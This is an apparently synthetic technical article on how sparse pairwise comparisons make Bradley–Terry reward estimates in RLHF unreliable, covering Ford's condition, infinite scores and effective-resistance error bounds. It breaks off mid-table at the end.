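# Sparse pairwise comparisons and the reliability of learned reward estimates

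## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of quality instead of a fixed set of right answers. Each judgement is a comparison, in which a person or another model decides which of two responses is better. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number, called the reward, to any response to any prompt. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses with high reward.

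A reward is a single number that doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to each of two responses to a question about mixing medicines. Annotators compared the first response with others 400 times. They compared the second only once, and it won, so its reward otherwise depends on how the network scores similar text. The next stage of training treats the two as equally good, although a few more comparisons might easily have moved the second reward to 0.5 or 3. In practice, hardly any response gets hundreds of comparisons, and the difference in evidence is usually between kinds of response that are common in the data and kinds that are nearly absent.

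### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual route from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a score r_i and sets the chance that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. The items can be chess players, language models or single responses. For a response, the score is its reward. Scores are in log-odds, so each point of difference multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

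| Score difference | Chance that the higher item wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an item's win probability levels off quickly as its reward lead grows, so large leads are hard to tell apart with few comparisons. An item with a lead of 2 wins five comparisons in a row 53% of the time, and an item with a lead of 5 does so 97% of the time. Five straight wins are therefore weak evidence that the lead is 5 rather than 2.

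Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to estimate playing strengths (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, for whom it is named, independently rediscovered it in 1952 (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023).

People's choices between texts do not necessarily follow this curve. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions under which they do. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the randomness in the formula represents disagreement between annotators. If the differences follow a normal distribution instead, the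 result is the closely related Thurstone model.

Fitting means looking for the scores under which the observed comparisons are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. Write w_ij for the number of times i beat j. If the outcomes are independent, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

log L(r) = Σ w_ij · log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) ],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. Each comparison contributes the logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to its actual outcome. With only two items the maximum has a simple form: the score difference equals the logarithm of wins divided by losses, so a record of three wins and one loss gives log 3, or about 1.10. (A record without losses has no finite maximum.)

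Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so statisticians impose a convention, for instance that the scores sum to zero. Rewards are even less constrained. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". The 2.0 in the example above is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same medical question.

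A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 99 free parameters. If the fitted model matches how often A beat B and how often B beat C, it also supplies an estimate for A against C, even if nobody ever compared them. Sparse data would be close to useless without such estimates. The same simplification is also the model's main restriction, because it can only describe preferences that follow a single order. As Fang and colleagues note, no set of scores can reproduce a rock–paper–scissors cycle, and collecting more comparisons does not help.

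### From comparisons to a trained policy

In the standard pipeline, developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. They sample two or more responses to each prompt, and annotators choose between them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 heavily overlapping comparisons. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled these comparisons into the data as if they were unrelated, so they kept all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged their contributions. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking contain less information than 36 separate judgements, but a raw count of comparisons doesn't show this difference.

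The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimises, on average over the comparisons,

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)))) ],

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again with the sign reversed. The difference is that the scores are now outputs of one shared network and no longer free numbers, so a comparison between two responses also shifts the rewards of others. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer the winner, but most teams discard the grade and keep only the choice.

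In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give the objective as

average reward − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, usually the model this stage started from, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. This stage does not use the comparisons themselves, so the policy has no access to anything about them that the reward model does not capture, including how many there were. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. It still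 maximises a Bradley–Terry likelihood, with a quantity computed from the policy's probabilities in place of the reward, so it depends on the same data in much the same way.

### Judges and comparison counts in present practice

RLHF is now one of several training stages. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning first on automatically checkable tasks and then on software engineering. RLHF follows, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. Pairwise comparisons are still used because no program can check tone or helpfulness the way it can check a sum.

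Both people and models judge the comparisons. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels have low noise and high bias. Leading companies have not disclosed what mix of the two they use, but they still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

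Model judgments cost less than human ones, so open datasets contain more of them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, tests four open datasets. UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, which use model judges, contain 61,000 and 270,000 comparisons, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which use human judges, contain 7,000 and 22,000.

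Larger datasets have mostly meant more prompts and more responses, so the number of comparisons per response stays tiny. Sun and colleagues treat as typical the case where each response appears in exactly one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 10,000 responses, that means about 92,000 comparisons, before any constant factor, but the typical dataset would have only 5,000. They contrast this with the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which compares whole language models. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in about 26,000 on average. The same formula is used in both cases, but only the leaderboard has enough comparisons to estimate a separate score for each item.

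*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents a sparse dataset of 5,386 comparisons on 2,243 prompts, with 2,357 distinct accepted responses and 5,329 distinct rejected ones. On average, an accepted response appears in 2.3 comparisons and a rejected one in 1.01. Experts wrote the winning response in 91% of the comparisons, so most rejected responses were compared only once and lost to an expert's answer. Two rejected responses to the same prompt may differ greatly in quality, but the comparisons provide almost no information for distinguishing them.

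### The comparison graph and coverage

The comparison graph records which items were compared with each other, which the number of comparisons per item does not show. Each node is an item, and each edge joins two items that were compared, weighted by how often. A single ranking of all items requires a connected graph, in which a path of edges leads from any item to any other. If the graph splits into two disconnected pieces, raising every score in one piece by the same amount does not change the likelihood.

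Reward data do not meet this condition. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the graph has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts. With one comparison per prompt, every piece is an isolated pair. The pieces are linked only through the network that scores all the responses.

Developers also choose a graph when a model judge scores the policy's responses during training, and NVIDIA's reports describe three choices. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before it grades them. Comparing all pairs would take 120 calls to the judge per prompt, so the developers arrange the responses in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes 16 calls. The circle keeps the graph connected and places every response once in first and once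 in second position, which offsets the judge's position bias. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs to get a cleaner signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaces the circle with a star, comparing every response with one fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. Any two of the policy's responses are then connected only through that fixed response.

These judges return grades as well as a winner, so each verdict carries more information than a bare choice. But they also learned to grade from comparisons. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the training data were HelpSteer3, votes from the arena leaderboard, and synthetic safety data. Asking such a judge 120 times about one prompt averages out its random errors but does not correct a systematic error on a kind of response that was scarce in its training data.

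This second kind of scarcity is poor coverage, which means that the comparisons include too little of the range of responses that matter. Even a well-connected comparison graph can have poor coverage. If all 120 pairs of sixteen short, polite answers are compared, the graph is as connected as possible, but it includes no long or blunt answers. Which responses matter depends on the policy, which changes during training. Liu and colleagues point out that training against a reward model can lead the policy to produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons, and the reward model may be inaccurate on these even if it was accurate on the original data. This is one reason developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from a recent version of the model being trained. Lambert calls the need for such data poorly documented, though several published training reports are consistent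 with it.

### Two senses of overconfidence

People call a reward overconfident when they mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

With few comparisons, the estimated score difference can itself be too extreme. If two equally good responses, whose true difference is 0, are compared four times, there is a 62.5% chance that one of them wins at least three. The maximum likelihood estimate then puts them 1.10 or more apart. Over 400 comparisons, a record of 300 to 100 between equal responses practically never happens.

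A score can also be reasonable but reported or used without its uncertainty. A record of 3 wins and 1 loss gives the same estimate, 1.10, as a record of 300 wins and 100 losses. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate, is about 1.15 for the short record and 0.12 for the long one. A range of two standard errors either side of the estimate corresponds to a win probability between 23% and 97% for the short record and between 70% and 79% for the long one. The range for the short record is itself only approximate, because it is based on four comparisons.

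Shrinking the short record's estimate towards zero would make it less extreme, but users still wouldn't see how uncertain it is. Reporting the standard error alongside the estimate would show them this, though the estimate would stay at 1.10. The standard reward model does neither. It outputs one number per response, and the usual training objective for the policy has no term for that number's uncertainty.

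## Why a few one-sided comparisons give infinite scores

A record without losses has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, whether it has three wins or only one. In the smallest case, an annotator compares responses A and B once and prefers A. Writing d for the difference r_A − r_B, the log-likelihood is

log L(d) = log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) ].

The log-likelihood is −0.69 at d = 0, −0.31 at d = 1 and −0.007 at d = 5. It keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it, so a larger lead always fits better. Statisticians say that the estimate does not exist, or that A's score is plus infinity relative to B's. If the annotator had preferred B, A's score would be minus infinity.

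A single loss is enough to prevent this. When A has w wins and l losses against B, the slope of the log-likelihood is

w(1 − p) − l·p,

where p is A's chance of winning at the current scores. The slope is zero at p = w/(w + l), which is where the estimate lies. With l = 0 the slope is w(1 − p), which is positive at every finite d. One win and ten straight wins therefore lead to the same infinite estimate, although ten wins are much better evidence that A is better.

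One-sided records are common when comparisons are few. An item compared k times with equally strong opponents has a one-sided record with probability 2^(1−k), because the first result can go either way and the other k − 1 must match it. Real differences in strength make one-sided records more likely.

| Comparisons (k) | One-sided record, equal strength | One-sided record, true lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
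| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 79% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 28% |

If 10,000 equally good responses each had five comparisons, about 625 would win or lose all five. Sun and colleagues treat one comparison per response as typical of reward data, and in that case every record is one-sided.

### Ford's condition

An item with both wins and losses can still have an infinite score, because a whole group of items can have a one-sided record against the rest. In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford showed that a finite and unique estimate exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two non-empty groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, the graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison must be strongly connected, which means that a path along the arrows leads from every item to every other. Ford worked with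 scores on a multiplicative scale, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves the same result for scores in log-odds.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no item in group G has ever lost to an item outside it. Adding the same amount to every score in G leaves the differences within G unchanged and makes each of G's wins over outsiders more probable. The likelihood therefore never falls, however large the amount, so no single finite set of scores is best.

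Ford's condition is also sufficient for finite scores. If the highest of n scores is D above the lowest, at least one gap between neighbouring scores is D/(n − 1) or more. Under Ford's condition, some item below that gap has beaten an item above it, and the logarithm of that result's probability is below −D/(n − 1). The log-likelihood therefore falls without limit as the scores spread, so its maximum lies at finite scores. Its curvature ensures that there is only one maximum.

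Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give an example with four teams:

- a and b play twice and win one game each
- c and d play twice and win one game each
- a plays c once and wins

Every team has a win and a loss, and the comparison graph is connected, but no path along the arrows leads from c or d back to a or b. The best fit gives a and b equal scores, gives c and d equal scores, and leaves a gap g between the two pairs. The log-likelihood is then 4 log(1/2) + log [1/(1 + exp(−g))], which is −3.47 at g = 0 and −2.78 at g = 5, and keeps rising towards −2.77 as g grows. In the limit, b beats d with probability 1, although they have never met and the only game between the two pairs was a against c. If c and a played again and c won, that one result would make the estimate finite and all four scores equal.

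Large, well-organised competitions can also fail the condition. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the 2007 and 2008 National Football League seasons as examples. In each season, each of the 32 teams played only 13 others. The Detroit Lions won no games in 2008, so their score was minus infinity.

Analysts can force a finite answer by adding a small number ε of imaginary wins in each direction to every pair that met, but the answer then depends on ε. Yan tries this on four items, where item 1 beat item 2 in two games out of three and beat item 4 in their only game. Item 1's lead over item 4 in the fitted scores depends mostly on the analyst's choice of ε, rising from 0.69 when ε is 1 to 2.40 when it is 0.1 and 6.91 when it is 0.001. The games determine its lead over item 2 fairly well, and that lead stays between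 0.41 and 0.69 over the same range of ε.

### What a missing link leaves undetermined

A disconnected comparison graph also violates Ford's condition, but it leaves the score gap between the disconnected groups undetermined instead of infinite. If a and c had never played, every gap between the two pairs would fit the results equally well, and more games within each pair would not help. Wu and colleagues suggest analysing such groups separately.

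Butler and Whelan sort all pairs of items by the paths between them. If paths lead both ways, the fitted win probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from i to j, the fitted probability that i wins is 1. If no path leads either way, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1. Butler and Whelan recommend checking the paths before fitting, which standard software does quickly. They note that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates do not exist.

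The third case can arise even in a connected graph. Suppose an expert's answer beats response A once and response B once. Both responses then score infinitely far below the expert's answer, and the difference between their scores is arbitrary. Most rejected responses in the expert-written dataset described earlier are in this position.

### When a finite estimate is likely

Analysts can check Ford's condition only once the results are in. To predict whether it will hold, they need to know how the comparisons are arranged and how far apart the true scores are. Earlier theorems covered special designs, such as comparing every pair equally often. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give a condition for any connected graph. They weight each link by its share of the comparisons times p(1 − p), where p is the true chance that one of the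 two items wins. The product is 0.25 for an even match and under 0.01 when one item leads by 5, because a lopsided match rarely produces the upset that Ford's condition needs. These weights form the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the comparisons determine the scores. Let λ₂ be its second-smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero when some group of items has only weak links to the rest. With d items and n comparisons,

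if λ₂ ≥ 2 log(d) / n, then Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d.

For 100 equally strong items and a design that treats all pairs alike, this requires about 1,820 comparisons, so a single round of all 4,950 pairs is enough, though the guarantee still allows a 20% chance of failure. If the best item leads the worst by 5, the requirement can rise to about 69,000 comparisons, or fourteen rounds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an estimate may well exist with fewer comparisons.

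Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, study random designs in which some pairs are much more likely to be compared than others. Let n be the number of items and p the smallest probability that any pair is compared. If the range of true scores is bounded, a unique finite estimate exists with probability tending to one, provided that np grows faster than (log n)². This condition does not limit how much larger the other probabilities can be. Reward data do not satisfy it, because responses to different prompts are never compared and p is therefore zero.

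### A thousand comparisons and one

A large dataset can contain a pair that annotators rarely compared. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simple example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

The thousand comparisons give an estimate that option 1 is about one point above option 2, with a standard error of about 0.07. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73, and the fit then puts it infinitely far above option 3, which is the right order but a greatly exaggerated difference. Option 3 wins with probability 0.27, and the fit then puts it infinitely far above option 1. The estimated difference between options 1 and 3 is infinite in both cases, and the thousand other comparisons do nothing to correct it.

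Their theorem uses a version in which the number of comparisons, n, can be anything above 500. Each comparison independently involves options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. With probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted rewards on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any chosen amount. This bound holds because options 1 and 3 are compared exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and option 3 then wins with probability at least 0.26. If the fit puts option 3 ahead of option 1 by g, a new comparison between options 1 and 3 adds about 0.73·g to the loss on average. A new comparison involves this pair with probability 1/n, so the excess loss is about 0.73·g/n, which has no upper limit as g grows.

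The bound of 0.09 is conservative. For large n, the possible records of option 3 have these probabilities:

| Record of option 3 against option 1 | Probability | Fitted reward of option 3 relative to option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never compared | 37% | Undetermined |
| Lost every comparison | 40% | Minus infinity |
| Won every comparison | 11% | Plus infinity |
| Mixed | 12% | Finite |

The loss is also infinite when option 3 loses every comparison, because the fit then gives it a zero chance of winning when its true chance is 27%. Together, the two one-sided cases make the loss infinite about half the time.

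By the corollary, a policy that picks the option with the highest estimated reward chooses option 3 with probability at least 0.09, and then gets a true reward of 0 when it could have got 1. A penalty for moving away from the reference model does not help in this idealised setting, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty as long as the reference model gives option 3 a nonzero probability.

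Zhu and colleagues add that the probability of failure approaches one as the number of options grows. With twenty options like option 3, each compared with option 1 once on average, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of them ends up infinitely far above the best option.

### Why unlimited data does not rule this out

Zhu and colleagues also state the standard theorem that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem is compatible with these results because it assumes that the set of options and the frequency of each pair stay fixed. If one comparison in 1,001 is between options 1 and 3, a million comparisons include about a thousand between them, and the estimate is accurate. Even ten comparisons between them reduce the chance of a one-sided record to about 4%.

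In the theorem about failure, the rare pair, options 1 and 3, has frequency 1/n in a dataset of n comparisons, so the expected number of comparisons between them is one however large n is. A large enough dataset gives good estimates for any fixed frequencies, but no single dataset size is large enough for all possible frequencies.

Reward data are closer to the second situation because larger datasets mostly add new responses, each with its own unknown reward. Consistency describes what would happen if annotators judged the same responses again and again.

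### What training produces instead of infinity

No training run reaches an infinite score. Gradient descent, the basic method for fitting a reward model, changes the scores in small steps proportional to the slope. For a single win the slope is 1 − p, which is close to exp(−d) once the lead d is large, so each further step is smaller than the last. If t is the number of steps times the step size and d starts at zero, then in the limit of small steps the lead satisfies

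d + exp(d) − 1 = t,

which makes d approximately log t.

| Training time (t) | Lead (d) | Fitted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.90% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% |

All four rows are based on the same evidence, one win. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the lead, so the final value depends mainly on when the developers stopped training.

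Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general version for models that are linear in their features. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, which for comparisons means scoring every winner above its loser, the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of gradient descent steps. The direction of the weights converges, so the order of the responses can stay stable or even improve while the differences between their rewards keep growing.

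Most datasets mix one-sided and contested results. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows that such data split in exactly one way into a part that allows perfect separation and a remainder. The combinations of weights that the remainder determines converge to finite values, while the others grow like log t. In the three-option example, the score difference between options 1 and 2 settles near 1, while the difference between options 1 and 3 keeps growing. This growth starts slowly because one comparison in 1,001 contributes about a thousandth of the average gradient. Early stopping, discussed in a later section, takes advantage of this delay.

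The lead grows logarithmically under plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps need not shrink as the slope flattens, and the lead can grow much faster. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam also favours a different solution from gradient descent and approaches it in polynomial time, whereas gradient descent takes exponentially long to approach its own. That analysis leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor for numerical stability. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) recounts that, with a fixed positive constant, Adam converges to the same direction as gradient descent. The size of a one-sided lead therefore also depends on the optimiser and its settings.

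These theorems do not cover a full neural network, but there is evidence of the same drift in language models. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study direct preference optimisation when each response appears in only one comparison and has its own parameter. They prove that every best fit makes the implied reward difference between winner and loser infinite. The strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model affects how fast this difference grows during training, but does not keep it finite. They argue that real training is close to this case, since most pairs have only one or a few labels and the policy has billions of parameters.

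Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. The loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Growing reward differences would produce this pattern, because each wrongly ordered pair adds more to the loss as its difference grows. But other kinds of overfitting would also raise the loss, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

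## How the comparison graph sets the size of the error

Even when all scores are finite, some estimated score differences are much more accurate than others, and the number of comparisons per item does not always show which. Suppose ten responses to one prompt form two groups of five, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5. Annotators compare every pair within a group 20 times. Across the groups, they compare only A1 with B1, and only 4 times. Every response appears in at least 80 of the 404 comparisons, yet the standard error of the estimated difference between A2 and B2 is almost four times that between A2 and A3.

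### The Laplacian and algebraic connectivity

The graph Laplacian is a matrix with one row and one column per item. Its diagonal entry for item i is the number of comparisons that include i, and its entry for items i and j is minus the number of comparisons between them, so every row sums to zero. The row for A1, for example, has 84 on the diagonal, −20 for each of A2 to A5, −4 for B1 and 0 for the rest.

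The Laplacian, written L, shows how much worse the fit becomes when the scores change. If v_i is the change in item i's score and m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, then

vᵀLv = Σ m_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. For items of similar strength, a small change v away from the best fit lowers the log-likelihood by about one eighth of this sum. Raising all five A scores by 1 gives a sum of only 4, because the change affects no score difference that annotators measured except the one between A1 and B1. Raising A2 alone by 1 gives 80. The comparisons therefore determine A2's place within its group far better than the gap between the groups.

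Algebraic connectivity, written λ₂, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. The smallest is always zero, because only score differences matter. λ₂ is the smallest value vᵀLv can take when the changes sum to zero and their squares sum to one, so it measures how strongly the comparisons constrain the scores in the graph's weakest direction. In the example, λ₂ is 1.5 and the other eight non-zero eigenvalues are 100 or more. In the weakest direction, the A scores rise and the B scores fall. Without the four comparisons between A1 and B1, the graph would split into two disconnected parts and λ₂ would be zero.

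### Effective resistance

Algebraic connectivity is one number for the whole graph, while effective resistance describes a particular pair. To find it, replace every comparison with a one-ohm resistor between the two items. If a current of one ampere enters at i and leaves at j, the voltage between them is the effective resistance R_ij. In matrix form,

R_ij = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L⁺ (e_i − e_j),

where e_i is a vector with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which inverts it on vectors that sum to zero.

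The analogy works because comparisons combine as resistors do. Adding an estimate of the difference between i and h to an estimate of the difference between h and j gives an indirect estimate of the difference between i and j. If the two steps are independent, their variances add, like resistances in series. If two independent routes lead from i to j, the precision (one divided by the variance) of the best weighted average of their estimates is the sum of their precisions, just as the conductance (one divided by the resistance) of two resistors in parallel is the sum of their conductances.

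A single pair fixes the scale. If annotators compare two items m times and nothing else links them, the variance of the estimated difference is about 1/(m·p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that one beats the other. For equally strong items p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the variance is 4/m, and the resistance is 1/m. For items of similar strength in any connected graph,

variance of the estimated difference ≈ 4 R_ij.

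Uneven matches carry less information. When one item leads by 2, p(1 − p) is about 0.10, and the factor for that pair is 9.5 instead of 4. Han and colleagues account for this by giving each comparison a conductance (one divided by resistance) of p(1 − p) instead of 1. The effective resistance of this weighted network is the approximate variance. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, the simple formula with the factor 4 gives the best case.

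### The two groups worked out

A2 and A3 are in the same group and have 20 direct comparisons, which gives a resistance of 1/20. They are also connected by three two-step routes, through A1, A4 and A5. Each route has a resistance of 2/20, so it is equivalent to 10 direct comparisons. By symmetry, no current flows between A1, A4 and A5, so the pair has the equivalent of 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 direct comparisons and an effective resistance of 1/50, or 0.02.

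Every route from A2 to B2 passes through the bridge between A1 and B1, which has a resistance of 1/4. The total resistance between A2 and B2 is 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.29.

| Pair | Effective resistance | Standard error | Equivalent direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and A3 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 50 |
| A1 and B1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 |
| A2 and B1 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 3.7 |
| A2 and B2 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 3.4 |

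If all ten responses are equally good, estimates within two standard errors of the true difference correspond to a win probability for A2 of between 36% and 64% against A3, and between 10% and 90% against B2.

The figures across the groups are only approximate, as they are for any record of four comparisons. If A1 and B1 are equally good, there is a one in eight chance that one of them wins all four. When that happens, Ford's condition fails, and the fit puts one whole group infinitely far above the other.

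More comparisons inside the groups hardly help. Raising the number of comparisons per inside pair from 20 to 2,000 grows the dataset from 404 comparisons to 40,004, but reduces the standard error of the gap between A2 and B2 only from 1.08 to 1.00. Adding four bridge comparisons to the original 404 reduces it to 0.81 and cuts the chance of a one-sided bridge to 1 in 128. The log-likelihood is a sum of three parts: one depends only on differences among the A responses, one only on differences among the B responses, and one only on the gap between A1 and B1. Comparisons inside the groups do not appear in the third part, so they cannot improve the estimate of that gap.

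The number of comparisons per item does not reveal this. Han and colleagues prove that when no pair is compared more than once and algebraic connectivity is high, the effective resistance between i and j is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of comparisons that include i, so the counts are enough in such a graph. But for A2 and B2, which have 80 comparisons each, this formula would give a resistance of 0.025 and a standard error of 0.32, less than a third of the correct value.

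The same arithmetic applies to the designs in which NVIDIA's developers have a judge compare a policy's responses to one prompt. For sixteen responses, comparing all pairs once gives every pair a resistance of 0.125. The circle gives 0.94 for neighbours and 4 for opposite responses, with an average of 2.8. A star compares each response with one fixed response, which gives any two of the sixteen a resistance of 2. Because these judges return grades, the numbers indicate relative precision, not standard errors. The star's figure assumes that the fixed response is about as good as the others. If it led them all by 2, each win-or-loss verdict would carry about 2.4 times less information, and the star would be less precise for any pair than the circle is for opposite responses.

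### Bounds on the total error

The formula 4R_ij is an approximation for large numbers of comparisons. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) looked for guarantees that cover a whole set of scores at once. They studied the minimax error, which is the squared error, summed over all items, that the best possible method has on the least favourable true scores. Their analysis assumes a known limit on how large the scores can be. Without one, the minimax error is infinite, because no fixed number of comparisons can measure an arbitrarily large lead.

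For n items, they show that the total squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate is at most a constant times n/λ₂, so the average squared error per item is at most a constant divided by λ₂, the algebraic connectivity. With N comparisons, the total error is at least of order n²/N on any graph. The complete graph, which includes every pair, and the star both reach this limit up to a constant. The total error is larger, somewhere between n³/N and n⁴/N, for a path, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours in a line, and for a barbell, which consists of two complete groups of n/2 items joined by a single link. In simulations with the Thurstone model, errors were also lowest on the complete graph and the star and highest on the path and the barbell.

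The range for the barbell is wide because it relies on λ₂ alone, which treats every direction as being as weak as the weakest. In the ten-response example, only one of the nine directions is weak. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the sum of 1/λ over all non-zero eigenvalues. They prove this for a related problem in which each judgement gives a noisy numerical difference instead of a winner. The sum is 0.75 in the example, but would be 6.0 if all nine directions were as weak as the weakest. The sum multiplied by n equals the total of the effective resistances over all pairs, so the conjecture implies that the average resistance determines the error.

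*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) bounds the error when annotators compare every linked pair k times. The method takes the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses for each pair, then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match these logarithms. Its relative error in the items' strengths (the exponentials of their scores) is at most of the order of √(R_max/k), where R_max is the largest effective resistance with one resistor per link. No method can do better than the order of √(R_avg/k), where R_avg is the average effective resistance. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the strengths are.

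The resistance bound is much tighter than an earlier bound based on the graph's eigenvalues. On a star, the earlier bound grows as √n, while the resistance bound stays constant because any two outer items are only two links apart, however many others there are. On a barbell, the earlier bound grows as n^3.5 and the resistance bound as √n. The barbell's resistance grows with n because Hendrickx and colleagues 

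connect its two complete groups with a line of n/3 items. With a single link between the groups, the largest resistance stays close to 1.

That is consistent with the poor result for the single-link barbell above, because the two results use different ways of counting comparisons. If annotators spread N comparisons evenly over the links of the barbell, the bridge is one of roughly n²/4 links and gets only about 4N/n² comparisons. The estimated gap between the groups then has a variance of about n²/N, and it affects all n items, so the total squared error is on the order of n³/N. The barbell is inefficient because nearly all the comparisons go to pairs within the groups, where they reduce the total error less than they would on the bridge.

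The theorem of Hendrickx and colleagues requires many comparisons per link. In a dense graph, the number per link must exceed roughly the total number of links, whereas most reward data have one comparison per link. The theorem supports using resistance to measure difficulty, but it guarantees little about sparse data.

### The worst item

A small average error can hide one badly overrated item, and that item may take first place. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, therefore bound the largest error of any single score. Leaving out a factor that grows with the strength differences between compared items, their bound is of the order of

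(1/λ₂) · (d_max/d_min) · √(n/k) + (1/λ₂) · √(d_max log n / k).

Here each linked pair is compared k times, λ₂ belongs to the graph with one comparison per link, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents. For evenly connected graphs such as the complete graph, this bound matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. For trees, which have exactly one route between any two items, the paper proves a separate bound of order √(D log n / k), where D is the number of links on the longest route. This agrees with the electrical analogy, because resistances along a single route add up.

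The last column shows that their general bound is far too loose for the barbell, which here means the version with a single link. The table omits constant factors.

| Graph | Largest effective resistance, one comparison per link | Total squared error with N comparisons, from Shah and colleagues | Comparisons needed for a small worst-item error, from Li and colleagues |
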